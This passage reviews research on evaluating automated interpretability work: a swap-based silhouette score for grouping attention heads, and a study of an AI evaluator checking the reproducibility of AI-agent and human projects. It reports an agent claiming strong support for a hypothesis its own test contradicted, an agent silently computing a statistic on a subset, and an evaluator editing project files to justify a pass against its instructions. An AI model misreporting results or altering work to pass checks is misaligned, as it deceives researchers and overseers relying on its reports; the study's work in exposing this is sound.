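Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly affect the model. The researchers swap two parts of each pair of heads separately. One part determines which tokens a head attends to (KQ), and the other determines what it copies from them (OV). For each swap, they measure how much the model's next-token predictions change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), the same measure as in OpenAI's ablation score. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

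$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

They then calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well a set of groups holds together. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A name mover that is 0.1 away from the other name movers and 0.2 away from the nearest other group gets 0.5. If the distances were reversed, it would get −0.5. The score for a grouping is the average of the scores of all its heads.

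| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average | Single pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
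| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The table omits the greater-than task, presumably because all its attention heads belong to one published group and the score needs at least two.

On average, both systems beat random grouping on every task. The experts scored higher than either system's average on four tasks and about the same on colored objects. The experts' lead was largest on entity tracking, where even the systems' best runs scored below zero. The entity tracking circuit also contains the value fetcher heads whose published description is in doubt, so heads that don't fit their description may still belong in the same group.

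The agent's best run beat the experts on the Pythia circuit, acronyms and colored objects. The single-pass system's best run beat them on acronyms and colored objects, and tied on the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit. But each system produced 15 groupings per task and the experts published one, so the best-of-k problem applies here too. On acronyms, the agent's scores averaged −0.02 with a spread of 0.17. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normal, the best of 15 independent attempts would average about 0.28 through variation alone, close to the actual best of 0.30.

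A fairer comparison would use the systems' average scores, or the best of 15 groupings by different experts. Picking the best run is still reasonable for someone who only wants a good grouping, because they can compute the score without knowing the right answer.

On four of the five tasks, runs with a higher swap-based silhouette score tended to match the experts' published groups better, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On the fifth, the Pythia circuit, the correlation was 0.03.

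The method's main limitation is that it evaluates only how heads are grouped. A standard clustering algorithm could use the swap distances to get a high silhouette score without explaining what any head does. An agent could also group the name movers correctly but describe them all incorrectly. The distances may also be misleading, since swapping two heads that barely affect the output will make little difference even if their functions are unrelated. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

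### Checking the research by running its code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked whether research holds up when someone runs its code. They built an evaluator on Claude Code that reads a project's plan and report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. It fills in a yes-or-no checklist. They used it on 30 interpretability projects: ten in which an AI agent replicated known research, ten in which the agent explored an open question, and ten by human researchers.

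On average, the human projects passed 78.9% of the checks, the AI replications passed 75.0%, and the open-ended AI projects passed 75.7%. More than 90% of all the projects had at least one reproducibility failure.

An AI agent trying to replicate the indirect-object circuit reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But in its own test, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original preference for the right name, which means the circuit on its own slightly favored the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion from its training data. An evaluator comparing the agent's report with the published account could have given it credit for that conclusion. In the acronym replication, the agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without saying so, and the evaluator got 0.72 from the full set.

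The human projects also had problems. One, on removing concepts from language models, reported tests of how well the removal resisted attacks, but its public code didn't include them. Another, on how models track characters' beliefs, contained a notebook file that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. Both problems prevent other researchers from checking part of the work, though neither shows that the findings were wrong. The human researchers did better on statistics, with six of their ten projects reporting suitable measures of uncertainty, compared with none of the 20 AI projects.

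The similar pass rates don't show that the AI research was as good as the human research. The projects covered different questions, and the human code was larger and harder to check. The AI agent also had instructions to produce its files in the format the evaluator expected. Some checks, such as one that penalizes repeated code, have little to do with whether a finding is true. Human experts agreed with the evaluator on the repeated-code check for only 30–40% of projects.

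The evaluator's record is mixed. Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 problems. The evaluator caught 67 of these and reported 51 more that the reviewers had missed. The reviewers were three of the study's authors, and only one checked each project, so a second reviewer might have found some of the 51 or rejected them. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then tightened the instructions, limited file access and logged every change.
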